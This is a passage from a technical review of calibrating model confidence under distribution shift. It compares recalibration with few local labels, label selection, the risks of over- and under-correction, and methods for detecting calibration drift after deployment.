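The certificate cannot show that a calibrator has succeeded, because a low bound can mean that the calibrator is good, that the sample is small, or that errors in opposite directions cancel. Showing success requires an upper limit on calibration error, and proving one takes a further assumption, because accuracy could change sharply between the confidence values in the sample. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proves an upper limit by assuming that accuracy, as a function of confidence, has bounded variation, meaning that its rises and falls add up to a limited total. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) instead uses a different measure of calibration error. For every interval of confidence, it averages the outcome minus the confidence, counting answers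 outside the interval as zero, and then takes the largest absolute value of these averages. A developer can estimate this quantity with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Some developers need only to keep the error rate among accepted answers within a limit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares rules for choosing the acceptance threshold in four domains, with 1,000 calibration examples in each. With a rule based on the measured error rate alone, the error rate stayed within the limit in 20 of 40 cases. With Learn then Test, a rule that adds a margin for sampling error, it stayed within the limit in 39.

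A less demanding compromise is to test only for average error. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends labelling a small sample for each new system or time window and testing whether the calibrated judge is right on average. If the test fails, the developer refits the calibrator or declines to report an estimate. A judge that passes may still be miscalibrated within subgroups.

### How many labels other systems needed

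Recent work on other systems also finds that a few dozen local labels can help, although the number needed depends on the calibrator. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a model that picks one of the options a user supplies, on 1,065 synthetic questions. They grouped the questions by type and number of options, fitted a calibrator for each group, and averaged the groups' ECEs.

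The average ECE was 0.143 without recalibration. Fitting a temperature on ten labels per group reduced it to 0.089, and using 320 labels per group only reduced it further to 0.078. Platt scaling, which fits two parameters instead of one, overtook temperature scaling at 40 labels per group and reached 0.046 with 320. Platt scaling can therefore be the better choice when there are enough local labels to fit both parameters.

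The grouping of questions mattered as much as the number of labels. Laya was overconfident on questions with twelve options and slightly underconfident on those with three to five, so the groups needed corrections in opposite directions. Using a single temperature for all the questions raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173.

In these results, the calibration and test questions came from the same seven collections. When Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six collections and tested them on the seventh, the average ECE was 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they mixed the collections. Recalibration helped 31 of the 33 versions of the model when the collections were mixed, but only 21 when the test collection was new. Language models wrote and labelled all the questions, so real traffic could differ more from the calibration questions than a new collection did.

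In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) compared a calibrator fitted on another dataset with one fitted on the first ten minutes of each new set of recordings (about 120 five-second clips). The table gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for one of the sets.

| Classifier | Uncalibrated | Platt scaling, other dataset | Platt scaling, first ten minutes |
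|---|---|---|---|
| AudioProtoPNet | −1.2 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Perch v2 | −15.9 | −12.9 | −2.2 |
| ConvNeXt | −16.1 | −14.8 | −15.5 |

Local labels corrected the average error of two classifiers but barely changed that of the third, for which a local temperature worked better (−4.1). The comparison favours the local calibrators because they had separate parameters for each species, which the transferred ones could not have because the datasets contain different species. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out in the average error.

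*Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (2026) reports that an isotonic calibrator for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, no longer matched success rates when transferred to a new collection of predictions. Local recalibration with about 30 labelled examples lowered ECE, even for quality thresholds where the raw scores were already fairly well calibrated. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted corrections for LLM judges on 20 to 320 human labels, and the corrected judgments beat the raw ones on accuracy, calibration error and cross-entropy across all the paper's datasets.

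More labels may not help much if the task is too varied. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) adjusted LLM judges' ratings on a five-point scale to match human ratings. Ten times as many labels reduced the average error by only 4.3%. BiGGen Bench, which has its own grading criteria for each question, was much harder to calibrate than the other four datasets. The researchers recommend a separate calibrator for each task or criterion. They measured error as the distance between ratings, so the 4.3% doesn't carry over directly to confidence.

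Two results limit the general case for collecting a few local labels. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) found that, in simulations with many input features, Platt scaling failed with 100 labels and worked with 20,000. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt scaling fitted on one dataset and transferred to others improved calibration on every other dataset tested. It occasionally beat the local calibrator, and the paper attributes those cases to the original confidence having too little consistent error for the local calibrator to learn from.

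### Which deployment examples to label

Recalibrating on recent labels can make calibration worse if the labels cover too short a period. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement, where clicks supply labels with almost no extra effort. For each test day, Liu recalibrated three models on data from the preceding six hours, usually the evening before. These periods contained 620,000 to a million labelled examples, yet recalibration raised ECE in about a third of cases.

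With so many labels, sampling error can't be the main cause. In the worst case, the model's predictions had been too low the evening before, so the calibrator raised the next day's predictions. Those were already slightly too high, and ECE rose from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

Liu then varied the period on a fixed group of test days and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

| Labels used | Cases made worse, out of 36 |
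|---|---|
| Preceding hour | 15 to 18 |
| Preceding 12 hours | 3 to 5 |
| Preceding 12 hours, thinned to the size of one hour | 4 to 7 |
| Preceding 24 hours | 9 to 11 |

The thinned sample had about 93,000 labels and kept 88% of the full 12-hour sample's advantage over the one-hour sample. Spreading the labels over time therefore mattered far more than increasing their number. The worse result for 24 hours shows that a longer period isn't always better. Liu could not separate the effect of the labels' age from the effect of the hours they covered, and the data span only ten days in 2014.

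A developer can also choose individual examples to label, for instance by labelling more of those the model is uncertain about. This changes the mix, so the results need importance weights. The developer knows these weights exactly because they chose how often to label each kind of example.

*Active Testing* (2021) develops this idea into a method that picks examples at random, with informative ones more likely to be picked, then weights them to remove the resulting bias. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds another model's predictions to reduce the noise further. Its estimates stay unbiased, and its confidence intervals reach the intended coverage with substantially fewer labels.

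These methods estimate a model's average loss, which helps with checking a calibrator, but the examples they choose may not be the best ones for fitting it. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) is closer to the fitting problem because it labels the examples with the highest estimated calibration error, but it uses them to train the classifier itself. A random sample spread across times and types of task is simpler and needs no weights.

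The labels must also serve two purposes, fitting the calibrator and checking it. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats this as a budget in which a more complex combination of judges needs more labels for fitting, leaving fewer to test whether the complexity helped. Khan and Misri avoid a fixed division by splitting their labels into five parts and testing on each part in turn after fitting on the other four. Isotonic regression had an average ECE of zero on the labels used to fit it and 0.108 on the held-out labels.

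### When labels are missing or unreliable

Before launch, a system has no deployment examples to label. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrates language models' forecasts of experimental results with past outcomes from the same field, and notes that this is impossible for a new type of experiment. A developer without deployment examples has to rely on other domains. In the judge experiment, the temperature pooled from seven domains did nearly as well as the local one, so a pooled temperature is a reasonable starting point until the first labels arrive.

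**Rare events.** If an event occurs in one input out of 1,000, a random sample of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 labels. In a ten-minute recording without a certain rare bird, every label for that species is "absent", so Platt scaling cannot use them to estimate when a high score would be right. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) looks for rare categories by alternately calibrating the classifier's scores on the labels collected so far and using those scores to choose what to label next. This finds rare examples faster when the classifier gives them higher scores than other inputs, but examples the classifier confidently misses remain hard to find.

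**Answers that are hard to check.** The word-overlap rule that Afrin and Shihab used for summaries left 65% of them to a small language model. Replacing that model's decisions with a fixed overlap threshold gave the same label for only 32.5% of the summaries, compared with 80% of the questions about misconceptions.

When Afrin and Shihab relabelled these two domains with fixed thresholds, the average improvement from source-fitted Platt scaling rose from 0.052 to between 0.095 and 0.098. This increase, from regrading only two of the eight domains, is about as large as many of the differences between calibrators. Sixteen deployment labels can calibrate a judge only to the grading standard that produced them, and an unreliable standard can distort both the fit and the test.

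## What goes wrong when the chosen set differs from deployment

A developer who expects a shift has to rely on a chosen set of out-of-distribution samples until deployment labels arrive. If deployment differs from that set, the calibrator may lower confidence too much or too little, or fail to account for changes in which answers are correct. Even a calibrator that improves the Brier score can lead to worse decisions.

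### Too much correction

In the two-class example, the model gets 95% of in-distribution images right, and its logit margin is 4 on every image. Adding ten unrelated images for every 100 in-distribution images raised the temperature from 1.36 to 1.74 and lowered confidence from 0.95 to 0.909. If the margin is still 4 on every deployment image, the calibration error depends only on the model's accuracy on those images.

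| Accuracy in deployment | Error without unrelated images (points) | Error with unrelated images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 4.1 |
| 93% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 85% | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 70% | 25.0 | 20.9 |

The two errors are equal when accuracy is about 93%, halfway between the two confidences. The unrelated images reduce the error if accuracy is lower than that and increase it if accuracy is higher. The change is at most 4.1 points, because that is how far the images moved the confidence.

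A test on mixed data can hide the harm to familiar images. Suppose half the deployment images are familiar and the model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are shifted and it gets 85% right. Overall accuracy is 90%, so calibrating with the unrelated images seems to cut ECE from 5.0 to 0.9 points. But if the developer measures each half separately, the average error is 5.0 points with or without those images, because the shifted half improves by 4.1 points and the familiar half worsens by the same amount.

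Overcorrection can also happen on shifted images if the model is already less confident on them. If the margin falls to 3 and accuracy to 90%, the ordinary temperature of 1.36 gives a confidence of 0.90, which matches the accuracy. The higher temperature gives 0.85, which is too low.

Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off between in-distribution calibration and calibration under shift on five of their eight tasks: retina photographs, tissue slides, chest X-rays and the two tasks with new subtypes of familiar classes. Calibrators that used textures had much lower errors under shift, but some had substantially higher errors on in-distribution images. The effect of textures on in-distribution calibration was also statistically significant.

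Other ways of lowering confidence can also worsen in-distribution calibration. Among classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, those trained with label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the best raw calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks, but were often less well calibrated in distribution.

When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three networks in an ensemble, adding textures often worsened calibration, even under shift. This happened on retina photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, and the harm was greater on in-distribution images. It made no difference whether they calibrated each network before averaging or calibrated the average.

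A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence where it should be lower. Suppose three networks each put 0.95 on one of two classes. If all three agree, the average is 0.95, and if one disagrees, it is 0.65. Distribution shift tends to make disagreement more common, so the ensemble's confidence falls even without texture calibration. When all three agree, they are probably right more than 95% of the time, since they don't all make the same mistakes. A confidence of 0.95 is then too low, and calibrating with textures would reduce it further, to 0.909.

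For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each network before averaging, without textures. Calibrating before averaging gave lower errors under shift, though calibrating afterwards was better on in-distribution data. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models calibrated this way had the best results in the study.

### Too little correction

When deployment accuracy falls to 70%, the unrelated images in the example still leave an error of 20.9 points. To remove that error, the developer would have to add 125 unrelated images for every 100 in-distribution ones. Confidence on familiar images would then be 0.70, 25 points too low.

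Kim and Kwon found errors of this size on three difficult versions of ImageNet. The table gives ECE in percent for DenseNet201, and the last column gives the range over all four networks they tested.

| Test images | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Energy-based scaling | Energy-based scaling, four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs selected to be hard) | 36.2 | 33.8 | 24.8 | 17.3 to 24.8 |
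| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 26.8 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 9.2 to 15.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 28.1 | 25.6 | 17.1 | 10.2 to 17.1 |

Energy-based scaling had the lowest ECE of the five calibrators in all of these tests, but it removed less than a third of DenseNet201's calibration error on ImageNet-A. On photographs selected to be hard, a model's accuracy can fall much further than its confidence, and neither ordinary ImageNet photographs nor textures show how large that gap will be.

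The four networks are older designs, and current models may do better, as the fine-tuned foundation models tested by Roschewitz and colleagues did under shift. Those tests included DomainNet, whose clip art, paintings and sketches resemble the images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. But calibration doesn't always help newer designs, as ConvNeXt's results on ImageNet-A showed.

In question answering, too, the chosen set can leave most of the problem uncorrected, as when no other dataset helped much with HotpotQA.

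### Familiar inputs with new answers

Deployment can differ from the calibration data even when every input looks familiar. For example, the question "Who is the prime minister?" is the same before and after an election, but the correct answer may change. A model that learned the old answer will keep giving it with the same confidence.

A calibrator can learn from strange-looking inputs, such as textures, how the model's logits behave on images that don't resemble mammograms. But it can't learn about a change like the radiologists' stricter definition from them, because that change leaves the scans and their logits as they were.

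Suppose the model's accuracy and average confidence were both 80%, and adding textures lowered its confidence to 76%. If the new definition reduces accuracy to 60%, the model is 16 points too confident instead of 20. This improvement is luck, because if a different change in the definition had raised accuracy to 90%, the textures would have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 10 points to 14.

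Afrin and Shihab's artificial test, which reversed the relation between score and correctness, is an extreme case. Platt scaling had an average Brier score of 0.314, worse than the 0.25 from always giving a confidence of 0.5. With more examples from before the reversal, it would only have fitted the old relation more precisely. A developer needs graded answers from after the reversal to learn the new relation.

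### Better scores, worse decisions

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether calibration improved decisions. Their rule accepts an answer if the judge's confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, for a loss of 0.5. For each of 64 judge-domain pairs, they fitted Platt scaling on the other seven domains. The average decision loss rose from 0.507 with raw confidence to 0.728 after scaling, and coverage fell from 74% to 37%. Yet Platt scaling fitted on a single other domain had improved the judges' average Brier score by 0.052.

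Calibration can improve the Brier score in deployment while making decisions worse. Suppose a judge gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and 45% of answers are right in the domains used for fitting but 60% are right in deployment. Platt scaling lowers every confidence to 0.45, which improves the Brier score in deployment from 0.33 to 0.26. If accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.5, the judge accepts only answers with confidence above 0.5. It therefore accepts every answer before scaling and abstains on every answer afterward, which raises the average loss from 0.40 to 0.50.

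Temperature scaling would not change any decision at a threshold of 0.5, because it can't move a confidence across that value. At a threshold of 0.8, it could turn acceptances into abstentions, as Platt scaling does.

Scores pushed below the threshold can explain only part of the higher cost, which Afrin and Shihab attribute to them. The extra abstentions add at most 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.185, but the cost rose by 0.221, so the rest must come from accepted answers. The judges were also poor to begin with, since abstaining every time would have given a cost of 0.5, slightly lower than using their raw confidence.

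If the calibrator preserves the ranking of answers, the developer can restore the judge's old decisions exactly by moving the threshold until the judge accepts the same share of answers as before. This needs only unlabelled scores, but the threshold then no longer corresponds to a known probability of being right.

### Testing on each set in turn

A developer who has several OOD sets with graded answers can estimate some of these risks before launch by treating each set in turn as deployment:

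1. Hold out one OOD set.
2. Fit the calibrator on the in-distribution data and the other OOD sets.
3. Measure the calibration error on the held-out set, and the cost of decisions at the planned threshold.
4. Do the same with a calibrator fitted on in-distribution data alone.
5. Repeat for every set, and report the worst result beside the average.

The held-out sets should contain shifted data. Every answer on unrelated data, such as textures, is wrong, so the developer can learn little from it about calibration on images the model may classify correctly. The developer can still add textures in step 2 to see whether they help.

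Suppose there are one in-distribution dataset and four OOD datasets, all the same size. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 80% of the in-distribution inputs. Because every answer has the same confidence, temperature scaling sets that confidence to the average accuracy on the data used for fitting.

| Held-out set (invented) | Accuracy | Error, in-distribution data only (points) | Confidence after adding the other three sets | Error, other three sets added (points) |
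|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 4 | 66% | 10 |
| B | 72% | 8 | 67% | 5 |
| C | 68% | 12 | 68% | 0 |
| D | 44% | 36 | 74% | 30 |
| **Average** | | 15 | | 11.25 |
| **Worst** | | 36 | | 30 |

Adding OOD data lowers the average error by nearly 4 points, but the error on set D is 30 points, and on set A the added data make calibration worse. If the developer then fits the final calibrator on all the data, it gives a confidence of 68%, which is 12 points too low on in-distribution inputs. The developer might do better to find out what makes set D so hard and have the model abstain on similar inputs.

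The error in deployment can exceed the worst result on the four sets. Even if deployment came from the same population of datasets as those sets, it would have a one-in-five chance of being the hardest of the five. Deployment could also involve a kind of shift that none of the four sets contains. The check can't detect changes in the correct answers after launch, because all its labels date from before then.

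Results can look too good when the calibration and test sets are similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use web snippets, and calibrating on either one helped on the other. A developer who expects a different kind of text in deployment should leave both out of calibration when testing on either.

The worst result among several sets is unreliable when the sets are small. With 100 labels per set and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 4.6 points, so one set may look bad by chance. But if a developer compares many calibrators and picks the one with the best worst-case result, that result is probably too optimistic, and the developer needs another set to check it.

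### Detecting harmful shift after launch

Some failures appear only after deployment, when labels may arrive slowly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which may be discovered only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and loan defaults, which can take months. Developers therefore often monitor the inputs for changes instead, but these changes correlate only weakly with drops in performance.

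When outcomes are available, repeated testing can produce false alarms. A developer who tests calibration every day at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 18 a year even if nothing changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) avoids this problem with a method that works like a series of bets.

In the mammogram example, the model's confidence is 0.8, and the developer wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 60%. They start with a stake of 1. For each newly graded scan, they multiply the stake by 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 if the model was right and by 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 if it was wrong. If accuracy is still 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the monitoring lasts. If accuracy has fallen to 60%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 29 scans.

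Farran's monitor, PITMonitor, doesn't need a guess about the new accuracy. For each outcome, it computes the probability that the model gave to that value or a lower one, then ranks this probability among all the earlier ones. If calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely. If it changes, some ranks become more common, and the monitor bets on those. On artificial regression data, PITMonitor's detection rates were competitive with the best of seven standard detectors. It took much longer to detect changes that affected only some kinds of input.

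PITMonitor detects changes in calibration, so it raises no alarm about a model whose calibration is bad but stable. Fitting a calibrator on the wrong OOD set could produce such a model from the first day of deployment.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) proposes a control chart that can detect such a model. The chart compares how well two hypotheses explain the outcomes: that the predictions are calibrated, and that they need a particular correction of the same form as Platt scaling. It signals when the accumulated evidence for the second hypothesis crosses a limit. The chart uses only predictions and outcomes, so it also works for models whose internals the developer can't inspect.

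The lack of an alarm from a monitor is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* tests a betting monitor on a robot example with 500 steps per run. At the highest level of drift, the monitor raised an alarm in only 9 of 20 runs.

**Monitoring with a few labels.** *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few real labels with many guessed ones to estimate a deployed model's error rate. A second model guesses the labels, and the inputs with real labels show how far its guesses distort the error rate. Suppose the guessed labels give an error rate of 10% on the unlabelled inputs and 8% on the labelled inputs, where the true rate is 13%. The guesses make the rate 5 points too low on the labelled inputs, so the corrected estimate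 is 10% + 5% = 15%. The method raises an alarm when the average loss since launch is clearly above the pre-launch level plus a chosen tolerance.

The method needs no assumption about the quality of the guesses, but better guesses lead to earlier alarms. Each time step in the experiments had one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones.

| Task | Loss passes the limit | Alarm, real labels only | Alarm, guessed labels added |
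|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Language model given harder questions from step 200 | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

Guessed labels brought the alarm forward by only 30 to 40 steps, and by then the language model had answered poorly for about 300 steps. The alarm came at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses and their weight was adjustable. Most experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms further.

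Averaging the loss since launch also slows detection of late shifts. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then rises to 30%. The average takes another 333 steps to reach 15%, even with perfect measurement.

**Monitoring without labels.** A third method in the photograph experiment used no labels and raised no alarm during the test. Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods can guarantee a low false-alarm rate only by making an assumption about the deployed model's calibration that is hard to verify. This is a serious limitation for a developer who is monitoring because they doubt the calibration.

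*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical systems degrade, notes that calibration can drift even when accuracy is stable. It describes a method that uses regression to estimate how well calibrated a model is on new patients without needing labels, based on summaries of their data such as the average risk score. The method works only if the relationship between those summaries and calibration stays the same.

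*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between versions of a model to detect failures. Its method, D3M, gives the network's last layer a range of plausible weights instead of fixed ones, and samples many versions of the model from that range. It then records the largest share of inputs on which any one version disagrees with the average prediction. It raises an alarm if this share is higher in deployment than in 90% of samples of in-distribution data.

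The table shows how often D3M detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, depending on the number of unlabelled inputs in each test.

| Deployment data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

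The heart disease results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for 50 inputs. D3M also raised few alarms when a shift did no harm. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to later records. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M produced fewer false alarms than the methods they compared it with.

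The guarantees for D3M depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels. Without them, D3M can miss a change like the radiologists' new definition, because that change doesn't make the sampled versions of the model disagree more often.
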